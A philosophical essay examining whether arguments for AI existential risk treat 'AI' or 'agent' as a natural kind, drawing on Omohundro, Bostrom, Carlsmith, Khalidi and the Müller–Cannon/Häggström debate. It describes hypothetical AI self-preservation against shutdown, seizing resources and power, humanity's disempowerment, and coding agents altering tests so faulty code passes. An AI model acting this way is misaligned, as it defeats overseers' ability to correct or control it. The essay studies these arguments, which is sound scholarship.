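# Do arguments for risk from advanced AI assume that all AI is one kind of thing?

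## What do the main misalignment arguments claim, and about which systems?

An AI system is misaligned when it has goals or behaviour that its designers or users did not intend and would not want. Since about 2008, some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that misalignment in very capable AI could cause humanity to lose control over its own future, and some think it could lead to extinction. The best-known versions of the argument start from an idealised agent, which nobody had built when the arguments first appeared. This agent has a goal, understands the world well enough to plan, and picks the actions that best serve the goal.

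"AI" now refers to many systems that do not obviously resemble that agent. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, estimates a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its developers trained it by comparing its estimates with shapes measured in laboratories and adjusting the network to reduce the error. AlphaFold is therefore a predictor, meaning a system that estimates what is true or likely and whose training rewards only accuracy. It runs only when somebody submits a sequence, and it stops after returning a shape.

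OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, completes text. If someone types the opening of a business plan, it writes more of the plan. It was trained to guess the next word, or fragment of a word, in a huge amount of human writing. GPT-3 is a generative model, meaning a system trained to produce text, images or other outputs resembling its training data. This category overlaps with predictors, and GPT-3 is also one because its training rewarded accuracy about the next word.

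An engineer might ask a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to find the cause of a crash and fix it. A language model proposes a step, such as opening a file or running a test. Ordinary software around the model, called a scaffold, carries out the step and returns the result, and the model then proposes another. This cycle can go on for hours without anyone approving each step. In the risk arguments, an agent is a system that chooses actions over time depending on their expected effects on some goal. A coding agent at least looks like one, because when a repair fails the test, it drops that repair and tries another.

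### Two theses about goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in 2008, that a system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, gives the example of a chess robot. The robot can't play chess while switched off, so any action that lets people switch it off scores very badly by its own measure, and if it can foresee the effects of its actions, it will choose something else. It would also have reason to copy itself to other machines for protection. More computing power would improve its play, and its goal gives it no reason not to take that power from whoever owns it. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the argument to the claim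 that anyone whose goal is to play good chess, and who plays none while switched off, should try to stay switched on.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) sets out the thesis that some means, such as survival and resources, help with most final goals, so most agents are likely to pursue them. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. The usual list of such means also includes better reasoning, better technology and keeping one's present goals unchanged. The argument about survival starts from an agent whose final goal reaches some way into the future, because being around later helps only with goals of that kind.

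Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for this because it suggests an urge, and none is necessary. People have no drive to fill out tax returns, but most do it because the trouble from not doing it would interfere with nearly everything else they want. The thesis also doesn't depend on an instinct for self-preservation. Bostrom thought that for software that can copy itself, the survival of one particular copy might matter little as long as something with the same goal carried on.

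Bostrom's companion thesis, the orthogonality thesis, is that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. "Intelligence" here means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. A superb planner could in principle devote itself to counting the grains of sand on an island or computing digits of pi. This is a claim about what is possible, and Bostrom added that it does not guarantee that engineers could easily give a system the goal they choose. The thesis undermines the hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would come to care about the right things simply by being intelligent.

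Together, the two theses imply that a very capable system could have a goal people would hate, and that we can predict how it would behave even without knowing the goal. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the longer argument that usually includes this prediction. In that argument, people find it hard to specify exactly what they want from an AI, so its goal comes out slightly wrong. Meanwhile, the system improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities. When people notice the mistake and try to shut the system down or correct its goal, it has a reason to resist, and its greater abilities give it the advantage.

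All of this assumes that the system has goals. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini point out that both theses depend on this assumption, and they think it may deserve more scrutiny. They add that developers have goals and training often uses a reward signal, but that neither fact settles whether the trained system has goals of its own. AlphaFold, for example, has a purpose in the sense that people built it for something. In a Scientific American article about a coffee-fetching robot, the wish to survive follows from the machine having "a specific purpose". A reader could easily take that phrase to cover both a system built for a purpose and one with goals of its own.

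### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the argument into parts that a critic can accept or reject separately. The report concerns systems with three properties. They have advanced capability, which means they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They engage in agentic planning, which means they make and carry out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. And they have strategic awareness, which means that model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or losing power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware, and in the report's summary he describes them more loosely as "relevantly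 powerful and agentic".

Each premise is a claim about the period up to 2070, and each takes the earlier ones as given.

| | Premise | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | Whether such systems can exist |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | APS systems, and the people who might build them |
| 3 | APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, on anything they meet in use, are much harder to build than APS systems that would but still look attractive to deploy. | A comparison within the class of APS systems |
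| 4 | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth in total. | Some APS systems |
| 5 | Some of this power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power. | The combined effect of those systems |
| 6 | That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. | The outcome, whatever systems caused it |

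The premises are about APS systems, not AI in general. The first two are that APS systems will be possible to build and that people will have a reason to build them. The third compares ways of building them, and the fourth requires only that some of those in use go wrong. Carlsmith expects any APS systems to arrive among "a wide variety of non-APS systems", and allows that APS systems might not matter much. Carlsmith gave the first premise a probability of about 65% and all six together about 5%, and a year later raised the overall figure to more than 10%.

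Carlsmith uses instrumental convergence to support the third and fourth premises, but he states it more narrowly than Bostrom did, as an empirical generalisation that allows exceptions. He argues that, in general and by default, an APS system that already plans strategically in pursuit of a problematic objective will seek power in unintended ways on at least some inputs. Not all misaligned behaviour is of this kind. For example, an electrical grid controller might be designed to supply two towns but, because of a flaw in its objectives, supply only one of them during certain storms. This could kill people, but it doesn't involve seeking power, such as by breaking into other computers or fighting off the engineers who come to fix it. Carlsmith grants that even an APS version of the controller might never consider plans that involve taking power.

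Carlsmith's remarks help to place the example systems. He lists classifying proteins among the tasks that do not seem to require agentic planning or strategic awareness, at least at 2021 levels of performance. A model like GPT-3 is harder to place. If it merely writes out a business plan on request, it does not count as planning agentically, because it is not choosing its output to advance an objective. It might still do some planning internally while producing text, and Carlsmith notes that the text alone may not reveal this. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, does plan, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the board.

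Under Carlsmith's definition, a system is an agentic planner if treating it as a planner with objectives gives good predictions of what it does. A system that can only answer questions may qualify, as may one that has an objective only while it is working on a task, or one made up of many parts, none of which plans. Coding agents that work for hours came after Carlsmith's report, but the same test applies to them, whatever the product is called.

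### Every capable AI, or some of the AI that people build

"AI will seek power" can mean that every sufficiently capable AI will seek power, or that some AI that people have reason to build will do so.

A single counterexample refutes the universal form. Suppose a successor to AlphaFold is better at biochemistry than all human biochemists combined, but does nothing except predict protein structures when asked. If such a system is possible, capability alone does not lead to power-seeking. The "some" form is compatible with any number of such harmless systems. Supporting it requires reasons to think that people will build systems of the relevant sort and that at least some of those systems will seek power once they are running. Neither form implies the other. The universal form could be true even if nobody ever builds a sufficiently capable AI, in which case the power-seeking it describes would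 never occur.

Much of the writing on the subject falls between these two. An author may say "every" but restrict the claim to agents, which excludes AlphaFold. Or an author may use no quantifier, as in "AI systems will seek power". That sentence has the same grammar as "mosquitoes carry malaria", which people accept as true although most mosquitoes don't carry it. Some readers will take such a sentence as a claim about every AI system, and others as a warning about some of them.

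Omohundro's wording is as broad as any, but it covers neural networks, theorem provers and other designs only if they are already pursuing a goal. The abstract of the 2008 paper concerns "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design", and Benson-Tilsen and Soares repeat the phrase when they summarise the paper in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, with the qualification "by default". In the talk, Omohundro applied the claim to "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system", including all those that other speakers at the conference had discussed. A few moments later, Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it.

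Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* that "any sufficiently capable intelligent system will prefer to ensure its own continued existence". Swoboda and colleagues summarise the argument as saying that "regardless of its ultimate purpose, an AI would likely prioritize its own continued operation". The neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton limited the claim to agentic systems at a conference in August 2025, predicting that "any kind of agentic AI will try to stay alive". Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*, a report for Fortune, summarises Hinton's view without that limit, writing that it is only a matter of time before "AI becomes power-hungry enough" to threaten people.

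The weaker form is as easy to find, often in the same works. Bostrom introduces instrumental convergence as a claim about goals that "almost any intelligent agent" is likely to pursue, but his formal statement directly below refers to "many intelligent agents". In their survey, Bales and colleagues first describe the worry as being that "some AI systems will seek power", and a paragraph later that "AI systems will seek power". *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps its claims onto Carlsmith's premises and uses the weaker form throughout that mapping: "Some capable, misaligned AI systems will seek power in order to achieve their goals."

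Critics have also attacked different claims. Steven Pinker, in a 2018 passage that Carlsmith quotes, disputed the claim of inevitability. He denied that there is any law by which "intelligent agents must turn into ruthless conquistadors", and offered women as an example of a highly advanced intelligence that had not. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems blog, took Omohundro to be describing "AIs of the kind we already have". That is broader in one respect than anything in the abstract, though the remark about the other conference speakers gives this reading some support.

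In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) reproduces Carlsmith's fourth premise with the word "some" intact, but maintains that the argument needs a much stronger claim, that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. If Thorstad is right, the premise relies on a general claim about agents that the word "some" hides and that somebody has to defend. A few dangerous systems among many harmless ones would be enough if the argument needs only what Carlsmith's wording says. Does each argument need the general claim or only the weaker one, and which systems satisfy its premises?

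## What is a natural kind, and are "AI" and "agent" natural kinds?

A natural kind is a category whose members share enough causal structure that people can expect what they learn about some members to be true of the rest. In *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks* (2015), the philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi contrasts gold, which is a natural kind, with dirt, which is not. If one sample of pure gold melts at 1337 kelvin, it is safe to expect the same of other samples. Cleaning one patch of dirt off a carpet teaches much less about dirt in general, because sand, oil and soot can all be dirt and have little in common except that somebody doesn't want them there.

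A natural kind is usually defined as a grouping that reflects the structure of the world rather than human interests and actions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Natural Kinds*, 2008), though philosophers disagree about what that structure has to be. The definition matters here because arguments about AI risk are mostly about systems not yet built. If "AI" or "agent" names a natural kind, as "gold" does, tests on today's systems are good evidence about those future ones. If not, as with "dirt", somebody has to show what the tested systems have in common with the untested ones.

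### Hidden structure, and the trouble with jade

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam revived the idea that kinds have essences. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, Putnam imagines a piece of metal that would have passed every test for gold in Archimedes' day but had a different composition. In some situation it would have behaved differently from ordinary samples of gold, for instance by separating into two metals when melted. Putnam thinks that if Archimedes had seen this and heard the explanation, he would have agreed that the piece was never gold. On this view "gold" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as those ordinary samples, even when nobody knows what that nature is.

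Kripke's theory starts from the same idea as Putnam's, that a natural-kind word gets its meaning from the things it refers to and not from a description. Hacking, in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same as Kripke's*, warns that the two theories differ beyond that, although philosophers often speak of them as one.

Khalidi (2023), in *Natural Kinds*, lists four conditions that essentialists commonly set for natural kinds. The defining properties of a kind must belong to all its members and to nothing else, do so in every possible world where the kind exists, be intrinsic to the members, and concern microscopic structure. Electrons meet these conditions, since anything with a certain mass, charge and spin is an electron.

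The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite, which contains sodium and aluminium, and nephrite, which contains calcium, magnesium and iron. They have the same texture, so a carver can tell from one piece of jade roughly how the next will feel, but a chemist can't infer the next piece's composition until she knows which mineral it is. Putnam thought many words might turn out to be like this. Tuberculosis has a single underlying cause, while some other diseases have only their symptoms in common, and when Putnam wrote, doctors were still arguing about which sort multiple sclerosis was. People had used all these names successfully before anyone knew whether each referred to a single kind of thing.

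### Which properties carry over?

A property is projectible if people who observe it in some members of a category can reliably infer that unobserved members have it too. Jade is a good category for projecting texture but not chemistry. Khalidi therefore defines projectibility for pairs of terms. We can infer "this is green" from "this is an emerald", but we can't infer "this is oval".

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that past observations cannot settle which properties to project to unexamined cases. He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before some future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds dug up after that date.

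People who test AI systems have a similar problem. If a system has accepted shutdown in every test, the results fit "it accepts shutdown" and "it accepts shutdown until it can prevent it" equally well. More tests of the same sort won't help. Choosing between them requires some idea of what causes the behaviour.

W. V. Quine connected Goodman's puzzle with natural kinds. For Quine, two terms are projectible if things that fit both count as evidence that everything fitting one fits the other. Richard Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, describes Quine's way of finding such terms as induction about induction. We see which categories have given good predictions before and keep using those. This method requires no claim about essences, and it accepts any category that has proved useful in a successful science.

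Boyd wanted to explain why some categories support inferences from observed members to unobserved ones. His argument goes back to a problem in John Locke's work. Suppose every observed member of a category has some power because of its inner structure. That is a reason to expect the power in other members only if their structure is relevantly similar. If people drew the category's boundary arbitrarily, there is no reason to think it is similar.

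### Species and causal networks

Biological species are the standard example of a category that supports good predictions without having an essence. Almost all fruit flies of the species *Drosophila melanogaster* have six legs, two wings and red eyes, but a fly that lacks one of these is still a fruit fly. No single genetic sequence distinguishes each species. Boyd argued that such a kind is a property cluster, a set of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. In a species, the mechanism might include interbreeding and natural selection. A member can lack any one of the properties, and the kind's boundary can be vague.

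Critics objected that members of one species can differ enormously, as queen and worker ants do, and that no mechanism inside an electron holds its properties together. Different mechanisms can also produce the same cluster of properties. For example, chromosomes determine sex in humans, while the surrounding temperature does in many reptiles.

Khalidi keeps Boyd's emphasis on causes but drops the requirement of a mechanism. In his account, a natural kind is a node in a causal network, meaning that it has some core properties that regularly cause many others. An atom of gold has a certain atomic number and one of a few possible mass numbers. These cause its other atomic properties, and large numbers of such atoms together have gold's density and melting point. Giraffes, by contrast, have both long necks and camouflage because they inherited them from common ancestors, not because one causes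 the other, but inheritance is a causal process too.

A category can therefore be a natural kind to a greater or lesser degree. Khalidi distinguishes how strictly a kind's properties are connected from how many it has. Electrons have few properties beyond the three that define them, but the connections are very strict. We can infer a great deal from knowing that something is a tiger, but with more exceptions, because a change in the ecosystem might stop tigers hunting.

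### Can people make a natural kind?

One possible argument that no AI system could belong to a natural kind is that people make AI systems. Aristotle offers an old version of it. As Fourie (2025) explains in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, a natural thing, unlike an artefact, has within itself the source of its characteristic changes. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Fourie treats AI systems as artefacts with several layers, from chips up to a trained model and the service a company builds on it, and argues that people may impose different purposes at different layers.

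In reply to the general worry about artefacts, Khalidi says that "natural" in "natural kind" means "not arbitrary", and that ruling out artefacts would need a separate argument. Thermostats show how an artefact can qualify. Some contain a strip of two metals and others an electrical sensor, but all turn the heating on when the room gets too cold and off when it is warm enough. They are therefore a functional kind, whose members do the same causal job with different parts. A thermostat does this job only if someone has connected it properly to a heater, so the essentialists' demand for intrinsic properties fails here as well.

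A class of artefacts can have identical members and still not be a kind. Khalidi imagines a billionaire who has a factory make thousands of useless widgets from one blueprint. We could predict the next widget's weight because the blueprint specifies it, but knowing that something is a widget would let us infer nothing beyond the blueprint. For "AI agent" to be more than a label like "widget", we must be able to infer something about a system from its being an AI agent that is not already in the definition.

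### Three ways an argument can depend on a category

An argument about AI can depend in at least three ways on the category it uses. This division does not come from the literature on kinds, and others are surely possible.

An argument for AI risk may make a claim about every member of a class, such as "any sufficiently capable AI will resist being switched off." A single exception would refute this claim. People can establish some universal claims by checking each member, but nobody can check AI systems that do not exist yet, so the claim needs a reason why capability would lead to resistance.

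Or the argument may use one word for two different things. Someone who knows that jadeite contains sodium might wrongly infer that a nephrite bowl does too, because both minerals are called "jade." The word "agent" can lead to the same mistake. In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, which includes a thermostat. Someone might reason that agents protect their goals, that a shop's recommendation program is an agent, and that the program will therefore protect its goals. But the first premise is plausible only for systems that can plan, and the program may be an agent only in the textbook's sense. The meaning of "intelligence" may shift in the same way.

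Finally, the argument may use evidence about some members to draw conclusions about others. Suppose researchers find that five coding agents sometimes alter a test so that a faulty program passes it. If the cause is a training method that all five share, a sixth agent trained by that method will probably do it too. The finding provides almost no evidence about AlphaFold, which was trained differently and can only output the shape of a protein. An argument like this can hold despite exceptions, but only if the tested and untested systems share the relevant cause.

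Keeping a term's meaning fixed is a separate problem from showing that the things it covers behave alike. Carlsmith, for example, avoids changes of meaning by defining APS systems and sticking to that class, but his definition does not show that what happens with some APS systems will happen with the others.

### Is "AI" a natural kind?

AI is not a natural kind by the essentialist standard. Early theorem provers followed rules that programmers wrote by hand, and they share no inner design with AlphaFold. Trained neural networks do have a common structure, since they all contain large numbers of adjustable values set by training, but this structure is too general to determine most of a system's behaviour. Similarly, Khalidi thinks "solid" is a good candidate for a real kind because physicists can say a lot about solids, but knowing that a substance is solid isn't enough to establish whether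 it is poisonous.

The label "AI" supports some predictions. For example, a trained system's developers will probably have to retrain it as the world changes, and Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, takes this need for retraining to be part of the nature of such systems. But we cannot infer from the label that a system has a final goal or makes plans, which are the properties the risk arguments depend on.

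Labels narrower than "AI" can be nearly as bad at picking out a natural kind. Ferrario divides the functions of AI systems at the most general level into prediction, pattern recognition and generation. The "predictors" include medical software that estimates a patient's risk, matchmaking algorithms, facial recognition tools and military targeting software. Ferrario compares this to grouping chairs with tables because both have four legs and support other things. This label is broader than "predictor" as defined earlier, because it includes systems that select the best action, some of which may be agents.

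Ferrario's remedy is to specify a function more precisely, for example "to predict a credit score from financial records", and to add the standards that a system must meet where people use it. Two systems of one kind then count as the same if they share a function and standards and meet those standards to compatible degrees. Ferrario concludes from this that there are real kinds of AI system, whereas some philosophers deny that artefacts have real kinds.

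That answers a question about identity, such as whether a medical system that its makers have retrained is still the one a regulator approved. It helps less with prediction because, as Ferrario notes, quite different models can satisfy a requirement like accuracy above 90%. Two credit-scoring systems might therefore count as the same while making different mistakes on an unusual application that no standard covers. Risk arguments are largely about unusual situations, so a kind that works for a regulator may not be adequate for those arguments.

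Applying Boyd's account to AI means asking what might keep the properties of AI systems together. In people, the ability to plan, a command of language and a wish to stay alive normally occur together, and evolution explains why. Engineers can separate these traits. AlphaFold is excellent at one task in biology and has none of the three. Some forces may bring the traits back together, such as demand from customers who want one system to do a whole job, or training on human writing, which is full of people planning and trying to stay alive. Whether those forces are strong is an empirical question that we can't settle by calling all these systems "AI".

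On Khalidi's account, the best candidates for natural kinds are much narrower than "AI". The philosopher Ruth Millikan describes copied kinds, such as the 1969 Plymouth Valiant car, whose members resemble one another because people or nature made them from one another or from a common template. The running copies of one version of a language model fit this description very well, and a test of one is good evidence about the others in similar conditions. Models from different companies resemble one another more loosely, to the extent that they learned from much the same text by similar methods. A language model and a chess program from the 1990s share no such history.

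### Is "agent" a natural kind?

People who write about AI safety disagree about whether "agent" is a natural kind. The case against starts with humans, supposedly the clearest examples of agents. A person's actions come from a messy mix of impulses, habits, emotions and rules of thumb. Calling the person an agent summarizes that mix, and the summary is useful because people are alike enough that asking "what would I do in her place?" often gives the right answer. A language model's choices might look similar but come from quite different processes. A sceptic can compare agency to personal identity as Derek Parfit saw it. He held that whether someone is still the same person is really a question about other facts, such as psychological connections over time, and that the ordinary notion can break down in unfamiliar cases.

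The sceptic's larger complaint is that treating agents as a basic type of thing encourages people to assume that a perfect agent maximises utility, a numerical score for how good each outcome is. Actual people and machines then look like poor approximations that will approach this ideal as they improve. The everyday notion of an agent does not support this view, and an agent can leave some pairs of options unranked without being exploitable.

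Someone who defends agency as a natural kind can ask which standard it is supposed to fail. If Quine's standard is the right one, "agent" is as respectable as many concepts in biology, because it is useful in our theories. The defender can also point out that many accounts of agency never mention utility, so an attack on utility maximisation doesn't affect them. The sceptic replies with a stricter standard, under which a natural kind must have either a clear boundary or a definite property that things possess to some degree, and this boundary or property must reflect the world more than our interests. The sceptic concedes that the concept "natural kind" may itself fail this test, and that failing it is not a fault in a concept.

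Requiring a natural kind to have a clear boundary is too strict, since many species would fail that test. The objection to the ideal of a utility maximiser doesn't depend on this requirement. Classifying a system as an "agent" could help predict that it will try another route when something blocks its way, but not that it will turn into a utility maximiser. Similarly, knowing that a stone is an emerald helps predict its colour but not its shape.

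Classifying AI systems as agents might also change them. Boyd discusses Hacking's objection that social categories are not natural kinds, because people change their behaviour in response to how others classify them. Boyd held that a social category can still be a natural kind if it matters for explanation or induction. Language models learn from human writing, including a good deal about AI, so describing AI systems as ruthlessly pursuing goals might make some of them slightly more like that. If so, classifying a system as an agent would still help predict its behaviour, but the label would have caused some of that behaviour.

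*Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), by the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton, treats agency more positively. It describes agency in terms of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent. The last column below gives behaviour that would suggest each capacity in a coding agent trying to repair a crash, though behaviour alone may not prove that the agent has the capacity.

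| Capacity | What it involves | What might suggest it in a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Detecting and representing the surroundings, one's own state and the available actions | It keeps track of the files and test results |
| Goal-directedness | Having or acquiring goals or values, and directing resources at them | It spends its effort on the crash |
| Expectation | Giving the available actions an expected value | It rates one repair as more promising than another |
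| Decision-making | Selecting and starting an action on that or another basis | It edits a particular file |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Forming and carrying out a sequence of actions over time | It reproduces the crash, changes the code and runs the test again |
| Learning | Noticing that a result differs from what was expected, and adjusting | It drops a repair that fails |
| Autonomy | Doing all this more or less without outside control | It works for an hour without asking for approval |

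Chai and Railton call the seven together a connected "functional kind". When a system has them, they work together and let it pursue a goal over time and in varying circumstances. Chai and Railton think of each agent as a point in a many-dimensional space, where clusters of points might correspond to types of agent. The larva of a sponge is a low-profile agent. It can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up is another. According to Chai and Railton, image classifiers and AlphaFold are not usually considered agents because they only predict and categorise.

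"Agent" is a kind in roughly the way that "thermostat" is. Different inner workings can do the same job, so the muddle of impulses the sceptic describes is no objection. "Agent" also cuts across "AI", much as Khalidi's example, "larva", cuts across species by including young honeybees and young lobsters but not the adults of either. "Agent" includes people, sponge larvae and some AI systems, but not others. Evidence about agents may therefore come from biology, and evidence about some AI systems may be irrelevant to agents.

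It is less clear how far the kind supports predictions. It is almost true by definition that the seven capacities let a system pursue a goal, as with the weight of the billionaire's widgets. It would be more informative to learn that having some of the capacities tends to bring the others. One reason to expect this, given by Chai and Railton, is that acting is a way of learning, so agency and intelligence can strengthen each other. Their example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became a champion at chess and Go by playing against itself. The connection is not universal, since AlphaFold became very good at its task without acting on anything.

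The projection that matters most for the risk arguments is from being an agent to trying to survive. Chai and Railton's own account suggests caution about this projection, even though every animal species might seem to support it. The earliest living agents had to solve the problems of survival and reproduction, or there would have been no later ones. People, by contrast, still specify most of the goals of AI agents, and the agents are free mainly in how they carry them out. A sponge larva dodges threats because its ancestors did. If a coding agent avoids being switched off, the cause must be different, and instrumental convergence is one proposed explanation.

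## Does the argument keep one meaning of "intelligence" throughout?

The best-known argument that AI could end humanity may use the word "intelligence" in two senses, much as someone might use "jade" for two minerals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make this objection to an argument with two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it (the singularity claim).
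2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, the broad kind people have. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines its subject as an intellect that greatly exceeds ours "in virtually all domains of interest". The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one has. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid. Even if a generally intelligent system might escape control and instrumental skill can serve any goal, it doesn't follow that a generally intelligent system can have any goal. Adding that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence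 doesn't help, because the orthogonality thesis would still hold only for the instrumental part.

### Using one meaning in both premises

Suppose "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises. Someone brought up to care only about making paperclips could ask whether paperclips are worth a lifetime's effort, and could decide to pursue something else. Müller and Cannon expect a superintelligence to be at least as capable of this. A defender of the second premise would have to say that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, don't reflect on them, never revise them, or revise them without acting differently. But people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

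Now suppose "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both premises. AlphaGo is already superhuman at winning Go and threatens nobody, because its planning covers only the board. Omohundro's chess computer becomes dangerous only when its planning extends to its power supply and its opponents. Müller and Cannon call this widening the "frame" and think it takes general intelligence. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may give up a battle to win the war.

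Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. According to the risk argument, it can work out that it won't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it supposedly can't work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this limit on its reasoning is arbitrary.

Müller and Cannon consider two assumptions that might repair the argument. The first is relativism. If no goal is better than any other, even a general intelligence could reflect on its goal and find no reason to change it. But a relativist who warns about extinction can only mean that it is bad by the relativist's own standards, and Müller and Cannon complain that nobody who gives the argument has stated or defended this view. The second assumption is that an AI could see that its goal is wrong but have no motivation to act on the insight, like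 a weak-willed person. They question whether this is possible, and whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous. The latter doubt seems misplaced, since a system with no motivation to act morally could still be strongly motivated to make paperclips.

### Does a capable planner have to question its goals?

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He accepts that a superintelligent system could reflect on its final goal, though he thinks it is unclear how often it would. But he argues that it would need a standard for this reflection, and that its current goal would provide one. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to care about ecosystems instead would judge each option by how many paperclips it leads to, so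 it would usually keep its goal.

An AI can sometimes have reason to change its goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip within reach. If it obeys, its captor will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, a Swedish mountain. The maximiser changes its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

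*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, on which more or less any goal and level of intelligence are compatible in any environment, from a weak version, on which each such pair is compatible in some environment. Cases like the kidnapping are counterexamples only to the strong version. The risk argument depends on an intermediate claim, that harmful goals could last in the environments where people will actually run these systems.

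Häggström also argues that the improved AlphaGo could consider whether killing everyone has negative utility. If "utility" means games won, it doesn't, and greater intelligence would make the system less likely to believe that it does. If "utility" means pleasure minus suffering, the system could agree that killing everyone lowers utility and then do it anyway, because it cares about Go. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong prompted by Müller and Cannon's paper, includes the same point, that agents can consider a proposition without being moved by it.

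Häggström admits that this reply could fail if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and learning them would compel the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. If it does, the paperclip maximiser would probably give up making paperclips, but that might still not save humanity. If the true morality requires maximising pleasure, a system that follows it might convert our brains into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

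Bostrom partly anticipates the objection in his 2012 paper. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, even if anyone who fully understood moral facts would be motivated by them, a system might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to understand them fully.

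*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects this separation between intelligence and values. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". This may be true of organisms, but engineers don't have to produce intelligence that way. The argument also isn't very reassuring, because a system whose values centred on its own survival could be dangerous to people.

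I think Häggström is right about the equivocation, because widening the frame is different from questioning the goal.

 

The first premise requires instrumental intelligence to be broad, which AlphaGo's is not, but breadth doesn't supply a new standard for judging final goals. A chess computer that took its power supply into account would still choose actions that help it win, only using more facts. Similarly, a general who gives up a battle is still trying to win the war.

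But Häggström's mechanism works only for a system that checks every proposed change against a definite final goal. People often don't know what their final goals are, and some AI systems may not have any. One participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that the usual arguments cover only agents with explicit utility functions that stay stable as the agents improve. Reflection might greatly change other systems, but nobody has shown that it would change them for the better.

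The first premise may also be stronger than necessary. Another participant pointed out that most people who worry about AI think only that it *could* escape control. The paper's authors replied that the argument may not require certainty.

### Learning and competence

The word "superintelligence" may also combine two abilities that can exist separately. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) points out that we call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. If an injury stopped the expert from forming long-term memories, he might still solve problems brilliantly.

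In people, learning and competence are closely connected, but AI developers routinely separate them. They can train a system, then release a fixed version that performs its task without learning anything more. They can also combine the experience of many copies in training and give each copy the resulting skills in an update. A fixed translation system might therefore be better than any human translator but unable to learn another language, while the algorithm that trained it can't translate a sentence.

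How well an AI system learns is different from how well it performs, and both can vary from task to task, so "superintelligence" is not a single quantity that a system has more or less of. Drexler thinks that confusing the two leads people to assume that any highly capable system must keep changing, and so be hard to predict. He proposes that separate AI services could develop new abilities without any one system improving itself.

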